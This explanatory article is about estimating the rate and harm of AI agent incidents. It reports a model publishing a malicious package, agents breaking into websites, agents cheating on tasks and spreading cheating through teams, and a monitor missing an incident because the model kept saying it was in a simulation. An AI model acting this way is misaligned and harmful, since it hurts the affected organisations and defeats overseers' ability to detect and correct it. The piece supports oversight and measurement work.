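The newer model is ten times as reliable as the old one but does 100 times as much damage. It makes just as many mistakes because the company gives it more work, and each mistake does more harm because nobody checks it in time. Greater skill can also increase the damage a model does. Mythos 5 had to get past several obstacles to publish its malicious package, and an equally reckless but weaker model might well have failed at the first.

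Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview posed the greatest risk was a judgement about what a capable model could do with the access people would give it. The figures for the model do not prove the claim, because nobody had measured the average damage. The average is especially hard to estimate if, as with wars, a few extreme cases account for most of the total. The incidents with Mythos 5 later in the year make Anthropic's judgement look sensible, although they involved a different model running without its usual safeguards against hacking.

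### When agents work in teams

Each of the four incidents in Anthropic's September report involved a single copy of Claude working alone. Сизов reports that OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had worked together to break into various websites to look for information.

Agents in a team might also copy one another's bad behaviour. If one agent cheats on a task and gets away with it, others that see this may do the same. Even an accurate cheating rate for single agents could then badly underestimate how often agents in a group will cheat.

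Suppose that 100 agents work one after another and each can see all the earlier work. An agent that has seen no cheating cheats 2% of the time, and one that has seen any cheats 90% of the time. Someone who had tested the agents separately would expect two of them to cheat. The expected number is about 52, because there is an 87% chance that at least one agent cheats, and most agents that come after it cheat too.

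With teams of ten, the expected number is about one cheat per team, compared with 0.2 for ten agents working separately. About 82% of the teams would have no cheating, while the rest would average more than five cheats each. A tester who tried three or four teams could easily see no cheating. Waymo's cars can fail together because they share a fault, but in this example one failure causes the next, so the order of events and who can see whose work also matter. Real agents may see only some of their teammates' work, or be less likely to copy it, so testers would have to run whole teams to find out how far cheating spreads.

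### Incidents that nobody noticed

A single confirmed incident refutes the claim that a model would never do something, no matter how many other runs are uneventful. But an incident by itself doesn't show how common the behaviour is. Calculating a rate from the Philadelphia tip would require knowing how many sensitive forms Haiku came across and left alone. OpenAI's deployment simulation starts from a known sample of conversations, so it can provide a rate, though not for events this rare.

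Even the number of incidents is uncertain. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach in July had not noticed the break-ins, and the Philadelphia police had not noticed the tip. Anthropic now knows of four serious incidents, but its first search found only three. The later, much larger search found all four, but it may have missed others that were hard to recognise for the same reasons.

Anthropic also tested whether new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after a run, would have caught the incidents. The monitors would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation and the monitors also treated the run as one. A count based on those monitors would have left out the incident that worried Anthropic most.

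The public also learns only what companies choose to disclose. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The Business Times reports that OpenAI had alerted more than 100 groups to the activity of its agents and was searching about 50 petabytes of data for more. A company that never searches its records will have nothing to report, so OpenAI's disclosures don't show that its models behave worse than those of a company that has reported nothing. Independent investigators can reduce this problem. Anthropic's agreement with METR gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information with it, initially for eight weeks.
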